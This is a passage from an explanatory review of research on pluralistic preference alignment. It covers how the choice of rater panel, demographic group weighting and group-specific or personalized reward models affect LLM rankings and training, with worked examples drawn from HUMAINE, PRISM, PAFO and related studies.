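Later experiments suggest that the advantage of a hard panel depends on the data. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version of the paper, adds tests of different weighting functions and panel sizes, gradient diagnostics, and a second preference dataset. It concludes that correction by sortition is "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel gives the strongest result on PRISM, while the Soft Panel is more competitive when hard filtering discards a lot of higher-quality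 data.

That finding fits the view that a hard panel's score depends partly on the quality of the comparisons it happens to keep. Soft weighting is less vulnerable to this because it keeps everyone with a chance of selection. The quality of a panel's comparisons is also hard to check in advance, since a developer would need a measure of quality that doesn't already favor one group's preferences.

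For PRISM, comparing the Soft Panel with Full PRISM is the best available test of weighting, because both variants trained on the same data for the same number of passes. This test suggests a small gain, about 52 wins in 100, some of which may come from answer length or the change to counting people equally. The Hard Panel's gain is much larger, and noise in the judge's rankings can't explain it. But until someone trains on more draws and on random panels of the same size, the result is about one group of 145 people, and the reason for their success is unknown.

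## Do different panels rank the same models differently?

In Sana and colleagues' experiment, different panels trained different models, and a single AI judge ranked them. The reverse experiment keeps the models fixed and changes who judges them. Any change in the ranking must then come from the judges' preferences, what they asked the models, or chance, rather than from training.

### A shared score with group adjustments

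Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ran such an experiment, called HUMAINE, with 28 models and 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Prolific's business is recruiting samples like this one, so it gains if the choice of sample matters. The data are public, which lets others check the results.

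Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 groups in the US and UK: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each participant chose a topic and wrote messages, which the software sent to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant compared the models on four qualities, such as communication style, and picked an overall winner. Participants could declare a tie on any of the five questions. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

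A separate ranking for each group would be noisy. It also couldn't show whether a young Hispanic Democrat's choice had more to do with age, ethnicity or politics. A single ranking for everyone would hide the differences between groups. Petrova and colleagues used a compromise called partial pooling, which works in four steps:

1. Everyone's comparisons determine a shared score for each model.
2. Each model also gets a small bonus or penalty for each group. A participant's score for a model is the shared score plus (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment)/√3. The adjustments for each attribute average zero, and dividing by √3 stops three attributes together from having a much larger effect than one.
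3. A number called τ, learned from the data, controls how large the adjustments for each attribute can be. The project's launch article, Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), compares τ to a volume control. If age groups differ consistently, τ for age is large. If they don't, it is small and the age adjustments shrink toward zero.
4. To get a score for the whole population, the method averages the adjustments using each group's census share and adds the result to the shared score.

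Shrinkage protects against reading too much into a few votes. In the simplest form of partial pooling, the method keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of a group's raw adjustment, where s is the adjustment's standard error. If the raw adjustment is 0.4, τ is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the method keeps a fifth of the adjustment, or 0.08. With more votes and an s of 0.05, it keeps four fifths, or 0.32.

The scores predict votes through a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. If a participant's score for model X exceeds their score for model Y by η, then

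P(X wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν),

where ν sets how common ties are. The table shows an invented example with adjustments for age only. X has a shared score of 0.30 and adjustments of +0.15, 0 and −0.15 from youngest to oldest. Y has a shared score of 0.20 and adjustments of −0.10, 0 and +0.10.

| Age group | Share of population | Score of X | Score of Y | X's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
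| 18–34 | 30% | 0.387 | 0.142 | 62% |
| 35–54 | 30% | 0.300 | 0.200 | 55% |
| 55 and over | 40% | 0.213 | 0.258 | 48% |
| Census-weighted | 100% | 0.291 | 0.206 | 54% |

X ranks above Y in the population even though the largest age group slightly prefers Y.

Because the method adds the adjustments, it needs only each group's share of the population, not the share of every combination. Like quotas on single attributes, it can therefore miss combined effects, since being both old and conservative might have an effect that neither has alone. Petrova and colleagues checked for such effects using tie rates. Combined effects explained 7 to 50 percent of the variation in tie rates across combined groups, depending on the country and the pair of attributes. The largest effect was 8.5 percentage points, for politics and ethnicity in the UK, where one combination had only 26 observations. Tie rates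 measure how decisive people are, so it's unclear how much combined effects would change the rankings.

### Age moved models further than politics or ethnicity

Petrova and colleagues measured how far each model's rank in a group of raters was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. The rank of Mistral's Magistral Medium varied particularly widely by age. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among 18- to 34-year-olds, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among people aged 55 and over.

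Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6 percent probability of being the best model in the census-weighted ranking, and it came first among older people in both countries. But it was not the favorite of the youngest Americans, so a developer who recruited only from that group could have chosen a different winner.

Petrova and colleagues give no margins of error for the rank shifts, and chance would produce some shift in every group. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move one several places. Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered most, because the age, political and ethnic groups were similar in size. However, partial pooling shrinks adjustments less when τ is large, as it is for age, so the age adjustments also retain more noise. Magistral's decline in both countries is further evidence of a real age difference,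 since the two samples contained different people.

Age differences in the ranking may come from the topics people discussed rather than from their tastes. Participants chose their own topics, such as health, sports and cooking, so a model that is good at the subjects older people raise would rank higher among them even if everyone had the same preferences.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* extends the results through June 2026, with 51 models and 23,707 people. Gemini 3.1 Pro now leads, Claude Fable 5 is fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has dropped to fifth. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 percent of the variation in individual judgments. Yet some models' ranks differ by three or four places between the US and the UK. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank higher in the US, and the Claude Opus and GPT chat models rank higher in the UK.

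These findings are compatible because a small difference in average win rate can move a model several places in a ranking. Suppose the models in the middle of a ranking have win rates half a percentage point apart, and one of them wins 50 percent of its comparisons in the UK and 52 percent in the US. If the other models' win rates stayed the same, it would rank about four places higher in the US, even though knowing a rater's country would barely help to predict their vote.

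Judging style made a much larger difference. For the most frequently compared pairs of models, win shares varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between people with different styles, such as those who found one model better on every quality and those who did so on only some. But Prolific works out a person's style from the same ratings that record their choice, so a developer can't yet use style to recruit a panel.

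### Region, topic and small samples in PRISM

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to rank its 21 models, which are now obsolete. They included only ratings of opening answers, and only from the 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of unguided, values-based and controversial conversations.

Their ranking method is based on a random walk from model to model. Each step picks a challenger at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the fraction of time the walk spends on it in the long run.

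The models' ranking varied with where the raters lived. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US raters, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The same raters held both types of conversation, so a change of topic can reorder models even when the panel stays the same.

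Kirk and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and ranked the models using each sample. The top ten models had fairly similar scores, and which of them did best depended heavily on who was in the sample. With 100 people, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, versus 168 in the full group. A win rate based on 14 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A panel of 145, the size of the Hard Panel, would give about 20 comparisons per pair and a standard error of 11 points.

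Each region has far fewer participants than the full group, so some of the regional changes in rank may be noise. The seven-place moves could reflect real differences, but they are weak evidence about Asia or Africa, especially because all the participants spoke English and did paid online work.

### When one panel chooses a model for everyone

A change in rank matters most when it changes which model people get. As an earlier section described, Kirk and colleagues let random groups from PRISM's representative samples choose one model for everyone, and smaller groups tended to choose worse. They also drew groups of 100 only from men, only from White people, or only from people aged 45 and over, and measured how well each group's choice suited the whole national sample and people outside the group's demographic.

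They measured welfare, meaning how well a model suits people, by the average rating people gave the model and, separately, by how often they rated it highest in an opening turn that included it. They preferred one way of choosing a panel to another when the first was at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

Representative panels of 100 usually did better than panels drawn from only one group. Panels of US men, for example, chose models that suited the US sample less well. Restricting a panel to one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off.

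Panels of White Americans were an exception. Their choices gave the US sample as a whole higher welfare than the choices of representative panels of the same size, but they left non-White people worse off. Kirk and colleagues don't explain why, but bias and variance offer one possible explanation. Suppose 70 percent of a population is White, and two models receive these average ratings:

| Model | White people | Non-White people | Everyone |
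|---|---|---|---|
| M | 70 | 50 | 64 |
| N | 66 | 56 | 63 |

In a White panel, M leads by four points on average, so the panel will usually choose it. In a representative panel, M leads by only one point, and with 100 people N will often come out ahead by chance. The White panel therefore produces slightly higher average welfare, but non-White people more often get the model they rate six points lower. A developer who looked only at the average would prefer the White panel.

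In the US sample, the most popular model received the highest rating in 45 percent of the opening turns in which it appeared, so many people preferred a different model. That share is well above the 25 percent expected by chance among four models. But the model competed against at most three others in each turn, and it can't be the favorite more often against all 20.

The UK sample gave similar results. Kirk and colleagues warn that groups may have chosen different models because of different preferences or different conversations, and that this experiment can't distinguish the two. They also had to use existing models because training a new one for every panel was beyond the scope of the study.

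### Panels can only choose among the answers they see

Two panels with opposite values can look identical if the answers they compare don't differ on those values. Suppose two answers differ by an amount d in how religious they are, and otherwise appeal equally to everyone. If w is how strongly a rater prefers religious answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(rater prefers the more religious answer) = sigmoid(w × d).

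When d is 1, a panel with w = 2 chooses the more religious answer 88 percent of the time, and a panel with w = −2 chooses it 12 percent of the time. When d is 0.1, the figures are 55 and 45 percent. When d is zero, both panels split evenly, and no weighting of the raters can recover the panels' disagreement from those votes.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models. They surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. Three represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

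Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged each person's scores. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to score the answers in a similar way.

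People's preferences were spread widely around the middle of both dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. People differed mostly within countries, and the five countries' distributions looked much alike. So a panel balanced by country could still miss most of the disagreement on these everyday prompts.

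The 41 percent figure probably overstates the mismatch. It excludes every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61 percent of the time, so many people were apparently content with a standard answer. Individual scores are also based on few choices. If the two dimensions were equally common, each person saw about seven prompts on each, and a typical American had only about three choices left on each dimension after the exclusions. Averages of three choices vary a lot by chance, while each model's score came from many more prompts. This would make people look more varied than models even if their underlying preferences were equally varied, but it wouldn't explain why nearly all the models fell on the same side of both dimensions.

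The problem also affects the sets of answers that raters compare. Developers usually produce these sets by temperature sampling, which draws each answer separately with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15 percent of four-answer sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30 percent contained at least one survival-oriented answer. Increasing the randomness did not reliably produce answers with more varied values.

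Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes an answer less likely to enter the set if a similar one is already there. They did this by asking one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. The prompt didn't name the values they were measuring, but coverage rose to 60 percent for traditional answers and 53 percent for survival-oriented ones.

To test whether this helped training, Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of answers to PRISM's opening prompts: temperature sampling from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated sampling from one Llama model. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always favored one chosen value, and they trained models on its choices. With either of the first two sources, the trained models expressed the chosen value more than the original model did in only about half of comparisons,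 which is roughly chance. With negatively correlated sampling, they did so in about 70 to 90 percent.

GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and evaluated the trained models, and real raters care about more than one value. The experiment therefore shows what models can learn from each set of answers, but does not estimate how much people would benefit. It also suggests that Sana and colleagues' comparison may understate the effect of changing the panel, because all their variants were trained on PRISM's original answers. Raters with different values may often have chosen the same answer because the alternatives expressed the same values.

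Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first turn of each conversation, a model wrote three answers using negatively correlated sampling, and the fourth was a default Llama answer.

HUMAINE has a similar limit. Participants declared a tie 65 percent of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner. The models may be equally safe, or ordinary conversations may rarely bring out their differences. Either way, the ratings provide little evidence about whether groups disagree on safety.

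### Separating group differences from noise and topic

Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in PRISM in which at least two people had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35 points on the 100-point scale. In 44 other cases, one person had rated identical answers from different models, and the gap averaged only 6 points. This difference suggests that much of the disagreement between individuals is more than random error, though many of the prompts were simple greetings and people may use the scale differently.

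Disagreement between individuals doesn't have to follow demographic lines. To test whether a group has preferences of its own, a researcher can compare it with random groups of the same size. Random groups differ from the whole only by chance, so a group with its own preferences should differ from the whole by more than they do.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry rankings to different groups of votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. They grouped about 89,000 votes by language, task and time, and also at random. Grouping by language produced much larger gaps between models' scores than random grouping, which suggests that people using the same language agree more with each other. Grouping by task alone made little difference. Rankings also changed considerably between language families.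 Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 among users of Afro-Asiatic languages.

Some of this could be overfitting. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, and a ranking of 52 models can fit 50 votes very closely by chance. Random groups control for this only if they are as small as the language groups. Language also affects the answers, so a model may rank low in Amharic because it writes poor Amharic rather than because Amharic speakers have different tastes. Arena doesn't record who voted, so it's impossible to tell from the votes how much of the difference comes from the panel.

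Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models and found that model rankings changed between subjects, even within this one website. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so the overall ranking depends partly on how often programmers use the site. They also found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. Users picked a winner in 79 percent of those comparisons, though the answers were often nearly the same, which adds noise to the rankings.

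The panel therefore matters most when models are closely matched. A model with a large lead, like Gemini 2.5 Pro in HUMAINE, is likely to stay near the top for most groups. A model in the middle can move several places because of a small difference in taste, a different mix of topics or chance. The evidence for a real group difference is strongest for age, but nobody has shown how much of that difference would remain if older and younger people judged the same answers. Community Alignment allows a modest test of this kind, because at least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts.

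## Does training separately for each group serve people better than pooling?

If groups of raters prefer different answers, a developer can train a separate model on each group's preferences. These models can give two groups different answers to the same question, which a single model trained on pooled preferences can't do, however the groups are weighted. Whether people are better off depends on how much the groups differ and how much people within each group agree.

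### When a separate model can help

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats preference modeling as a game in which a model has to pick one of two answers for a user. Let z be the chance that a given user prefers answer a. A pooled model picks before it knows who the user is, so at best it pleases the larger side:

pooled success = max(average of z, 1 − average of z).

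A model that knows the user first can pick separately for each person:

personal success = average of max(z, 1 − z).

The second number is never smaller than the first. The number for a group-specific model falls between them, because the model is given the user's group and favors the larger side within it. The table assumes two groups of equal size, whose members each have a fixed favorite.

| Group 1 prefers a | Group 2 prefers a | Pooled | Group-specific | Personal |
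|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

In the second row, the groups are 20 points apart, but training separate models gains nothing because both models pick a. For a single choice like this, a difference between groups matters only if their majorities prefer different answers. Even in the first row, a quarter of users get the answer they like less.

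### Models tuned on one group's feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model changes when its feedback comes from a different group. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five AI answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers had sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. All the raters drew from the same 1,761 answers, so differences between groups can't come from different choices of topic, as they can in PRISM.

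Ali and colleagues then built datasets of equal size from the ratings of opposite groups and used DPO to tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each dataset. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. An emotionally aware answer recognizes and considers the user's feelings. The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

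| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal against conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher |
| White against Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher |
| Female against male | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower |

The first two results are odd because conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet the models tuned on their feedback scored lower. Perhaps when raters find most answers emotionally aware, their ratings provide less information for training a model to distinguish warm answers from cold ones.

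Ali and colleagues compared each group's model only with the model tuned on the opposite group, not with a pooled one. A model tuned on women's and men's ratings together might have scored halfway between the two or better than both. The groups' members also didn't rate the finished models. The experiment is good evidence that a group's feedback changes a model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether conservatives, for example, would prefer the model tuned on conservatives' feedback.

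### People in the same group disagree too

Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White participants, 0.38 for both men and women, 0.39 for liberals and 0.44 for Black participants. Tuning a model on one of these groups therefore still averages over raters who disagree, just as pooling all the groups does.

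Splitting raters by demographic group removes little disagreement. Ali and colleagues found that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18 percent lower than women's. If half of the women called an answer toxic, roughly 45 percent of the men would. Two randomly chosen women would then disagree about the answer 50 percent of the time, two men 49.5 percent, and two people from an even mix of both 49.9 percent. The largest demographic effect in the data was that people aged 51 to 60 found the answers less helpful than the youngest group did. By the same calculation, splitting those two age groups would reduce disagreement by less than one percentage point.

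*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that grouping people by a single demographic trait usually did not significantly improve predictions of their answers. The exception was a set of opinion survey questions, where political and religious groupings helped most. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate several perspectives within each demographic group to estimate how populations would answer survey questions. By a standard measure of distance, their estimates were 8.4 to 26.4 percent closer to the real distributions than those of an earlier method that models populations more coarsely.

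Demographic groups may therefore be the wrong way to divide raters for many questions. Dividing them by politics or religion is more promising when the question is political or religious.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

Raters disagree within every group, so the developer has to decide how to handle their disagreement. Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, tuned the same seven models on each version, and measured how much toxicity fell compared with the untuned models.

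| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
| Take the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

In Ali and colleagues' experiment, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. This 8.4-point gap is more than twice the gap between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings, so how disagreement was handled mattered more than the raters' gender.

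They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses it. The near tie between the first two rows complicates this, because averaging hides disagreement as thoroughly as voting does. But averaging uses every rating, which may be why it helped.

Majority voting was also at an unusual disadvantage here. Each answer had about three raters choosing among five options, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Two raters who disagree always tie, and three raters often pick three different options. The "majority" rating is then just one person's rating, which may be why voting did little better than keeping one rater. With twenty raters per answer, or only two options, the gap could be much smaller.

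The amount of data differed as well. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the answers, so requiring full agreement left around 260 of the 1,761. The poor result in the last row may be due more to the lack of data than to any flaw in unanimous labels. The amount of data is a weaker explanation for the gap between averaging and voting, because both give one label per answer.

### Is a less toxic model a better one?

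All of these comparisons treat lower toxicity as an improvement, but raters disagree about what is toxic. GPT-4o-mini judged toxicity by one definition, which covers rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks, especially on cultural, racial or gender groups. It was also told to act as "a fairness and safety researcher". Two human experts judged 50 answers as a check, and the agreement rate was 85 percent. This suggests that the model applies the definition much as experts would, but it doesn't show whether the experts' threshold suits men, who found the original answers less toxic than women did, or conservatives, who often disagreed among themselves.

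A model could also get a perfect toxicity score by politely declining every question. Ali and colleagues had asked people to rate helpfulness, but they scored the tuned models' answers only on toxicity and emotional awareness, so they would have missed a drop in helpfulness.

In a fairer test, women and men would rate answers from three models, one tuned on women's ratings, one on men's and one on both, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Separate training would be serving people better if each group preferred its own model to the pooled one.

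Even that test would miss how an answer affects people other than the user. If a man asks a question about women, for example, an insulting answer affects them too. If toxicity matters because it harms its targets, the user's satisfaction is too narrow a standard, and there is a case for one threshold that everyone helps to set. The user's own preference is a much better guide to the length or warmth of an answer, which affect hardly anyone else.

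### Training specialists and merging them

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, did compare pooled and specialized reward models directly, though with simulated users. Their aim was to help people with rare preferences without making anyone else worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. They used two datasets:

- **Personal-LLM** has eight answers to each prompt, each scored by ten existing reward models. Zhao and colleagues created 100 users by giving each a random set of weights on the ten scores. The random draw was so lopsided that a typical user follows a single reward model almost entirely. The minority is the 15 percent of users with whom the others agree least.
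- **DSP** has answers in five styles. Zhao and colleagues gave each of 500 users a favorite style: academic for 60 percent, business for 25 percent, and literary, entertaining or plain for 5 percent each. The last three groups are the minority.

Their method trains specialists and then merges them by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. It goes as follows:

1. Train one reward model on everybody's comparisons. Its input includes a learned code for each user and some answers that the user liked before. The majority supplies most of the data, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
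2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's comparisons alone.
3. For every comparison in the dataset, take the specialist for that user's group as the teacher. Record how far it scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, and convert this margin to a probability with the sigmoid.
4. Start a new model, the student, from one of the minority specialists and train it on everybody's comparisons. Its loss is α × (the usual Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) × (the distillation loss). The distillation loss is lowest when the student gives the same probability as the teacher.
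5. Discard the specialists. The student needs the user's code and history, but nobody has to tell it the user's group.

The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons in which each reward model scored the user's preferred answer higher.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no user information | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
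| Pooled, with user information | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Reweighted toward the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Ordinary pooling predicted the DSP minority's preferences with 31.5 percent accuracy, worse than a coin toss, because it had learned to favor the academic and business styles that these users like less. In one example, a user with literary tastes preferred job-hunting advice in verse to a plainer answer. The pooled model with user information scored the poem 3.77 below the plainer answer, which implies a 2 percent chance that the user would choose the poem. PAFO scored it 0.66 above the plainer answer, which implies a 66 percent chance.

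Most of PAFO's advantage over ordinary pooling comes from giving the model information about the user. Adding this information to a pooled model accounts for about 14 of the 18 points that the Personal-LLM minority gained, and for 38 of the 43 on DSP. Specialists and distillation account for the remaining 5 or so points in each case.

PAFO's lead over reweighting is even smaller. The Personal-LLM minority consists of 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so the difference between 73.3 and 75.0 percent is five comparisons out of 300. Zhao and colleagues also tried only mild reweighting, with weights of 1.1 to 1.3 for minority users, which raises a 15 percent minority to at most 19 percent of the total weight. Soft panel weights can shift a group's share much further. On DSP, even this mild reweighting lowered the majority's score by two points, so stronger weights might have helped the minority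 but hurt the majority more.

The minority specialist comes closest to group-specific training as this section defines it. Its minority accuracy was 13 to 16 points higher than that of the pooled model with user information, but it performed very badly for everyone else. A developer who always knew a user's group could send minority users to the specialist and the rest to the pooled model, which would serve the minority much better than PAFO does. But sending even one DSP user in ten to the wrong model would lower majority accuracy from 78.4 to 75.5 percent.

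Simulated users make all of this easier than it would be in practice. Every literary user in DSP has identical taste, so the groups have none of the internal disagreement that Ali and colleagues measured. Testing used new comparisons from the same users as training, so the results don't cover new users.

### Tests with real people's ratings

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compared group-aware and pooled learning on real coffee ratings. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees from a public tasting and used them to simulate one comparison per person. From these comparisons, the pooled methods learned one mix of the four coffees to serve everybody. The group-aware method could vary the mix according to six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children, and working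 from home.

The measure is the distortion of Gölz and colleagues, applied to each group separately. It divides the average rating that the best single mix for the group would achieve by the average rating the group actually gets. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the group-aware method, against 1.25 and 1.28 for two pooled methods. That group therefore got about 93 percent of the achievable rating with the group-aware method and roughly 80 percent with the pooled ones. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no learning, gave 1.12. Pooled learning raised the average for the population but left several groups worse off than an even mix would have.

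The groups were favorable ones, since Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. They also prove a limit on what grouping can achieve. Call a group's residual the gap between the average rating its members would give their own favorites and the average rating they would give the best common choice. With unlimited data, the group-aware method guarantees each group at least

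rating of the best common choice − (D − 1) × residual,

where D is the worst-case distortion for the population, about 2.07 if people choose moderately decisively. If a group's best common choice is worth 0.70 to its members and their own favorites 0.80, the guarantee is about 0.59. If they share a favorite worth 0.70, the guarantee is the full 0.70. So group-specific learning comes with a strong guarantee only when the members agree, and if group membership says nothing about taste, the worst case is no better than with pooling.

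In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) took two public reward models for language models, both already trained on broad preference data, and trained each further on comparisons from PRISM's real raters, one country at a time. The seven countries were Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. With the smaller reward model, from OpenAssistant, average accuracy on new raters from the same country rose from 58.6 to 62.1 percent. With the larger and newer Tülu 3, it rose from 62.6 to 62.9 percent, and accuracy improved for three countries, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

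These gains, where they exist, may have little to do with nationality, because a reward model would learn about PRISM's prompts, short answers and 2023 models from any country's PRISM data. Oh and colleagues did not train a version on the same number of comparisons pooled from all countries, so the benefit of using a country's own raters remains unknown.

Another of their results suggests that the countries share many preferences. When they trained only on the comparisons in which a country's raters disagreed with the public model, average accuracy fell to 46.9 percent for the smaller model and 39.1 percent for the larger, both below chance. Their full method combines this filtering with weights that shrink as the disagreement grows, and after tuning it reached 63.4 percent with the smaller model. The weights protect against rating errors, but they also reduce the influence of the strongest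 differences between a country and everyone else, which are presumably the best reason to train a separate model.

None of these experiments compares a language reward model trained on one group of real raters with one trained on the full pool those raters came from. PRISM's data would allow such an experiment. A fair version would train both models on the same number of preference comparisons and test them on group members whose ratings were not used in training.

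### The case for going further, to personal models

If groups are too coarse, a developer could train for individuals. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent want caveats. A pooled model leans toward directness for everyone. Neither preference is a mistake, so averaging them doesn't bring the model closer to a correct answer. Someone who wants caveats and is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a model that is wrong for them in three ways.

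Gârbacea claims that personalization is a Pareto improvement, because people with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses. She cites improvements of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and classification tasks. But when Zhao and colleagues tested three existing personalized methods on Personal-LLM, two did worse for the minority than ordinary pooling, with accuracies of 50.3 and 34.0 percent compared with 56.7. A personalized model still learns mostly from the majority's data, and it can draw the wrong inferences from the little data it has about an unusual user.

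Existing systems are also unreliable with real preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding user profiles raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model by 1 to 3 points but lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter one by about as much. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that trained reward models' scores for personalized answers correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. Those ratings came from trained annotators, who agreed only moderately with one another and were less well placed to judge a personalized answer than the person it was written for.

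### What separate models cost

Dividing raters into groups leaves less data for each model. In the terms of the earlier discussion of bias and variance, a pooled estimate is off by the distance d between the group's average preference and the pool's. The group's own estimate is off by about σ/√n, where n is the number of raters in the group and σ is the spread of their individual preferences. Separate estimation is more accurate only if

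n > (σ/d)².

With a spread of 30 points, a group that differs from the pool by 10 points needs more than 9 raters, one that differs by 5 needs more than 36, and one that differs by 2 needs more than 225. Oh and colleagues included countries with just over 20 PRISM raters, which would have to differ from the pool by about 6.5 points to meet the same threshold.

Overlapping groups make the shortage worse. Ten yes-or-no traits produce up to 1,024 combinations, so 3,369 coffee drinkers would average about three per combination. Brodkey et al. avoid this by using each comparison to update all the groups its rater belongs to. Zhao et al. and Oh et al. started their specialists from a model trained on broader data, so each specialist only had to learn from its group's data how that group differed. Both approaches resemble the partial pooling used for HUMAINE's rankings, and they seem more promising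 than training each group's model from scratch.

Storage is a smaller problem than it used to be. Keeping a full model for every group multiplies the storage and computation needed, but a developer can instead keep one model and a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, for each group or user. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters on a single graphics processor.

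Knowing which group a user belongs to is harder. People rarely state their politics or ethnicity to a chatbot, and many would object to being asked. A model can infer the group from the conversation, but Gârbacea warns that the same inferences can reveal someone's health, finances or sexual orientation. A system with this much information about a user could also tell them what they already believe or find the most effective way to manipulate them.

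A correct guess can still lead to stereotyping. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* rates this risk as high for models that assign one answer to each group, and lower for models that represent individuals or the range of answers within a group. If 80 percent of a group prefers an answer, a group-specific model also gives that answer to the other 20 percent because they belong to the group. A pooled model may also give them the wrong answer, but not because of their ethnicity or religion.

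Separate models also weaken any shared standard. If a model describes the same facts differently to liberals and conservatives, it becomes harder to audit the model and to debate publicly what it should do. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization". Style, length and technical level would adapt to the user, value-laden topics would need safeguards and user control, and the same rules on factual accuracy and harm to other people would apply to everyone.

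People will disagree about where the boundary should be. On toxicity, for example, the common rule would cover answers that insult other people, but raters differ over which answers are insulting. A developer who personalizes everything inside the boundary must still decide whose judgments set it, which means choosing again between a pool and a representative panel.

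## What can replace one averaged reward?

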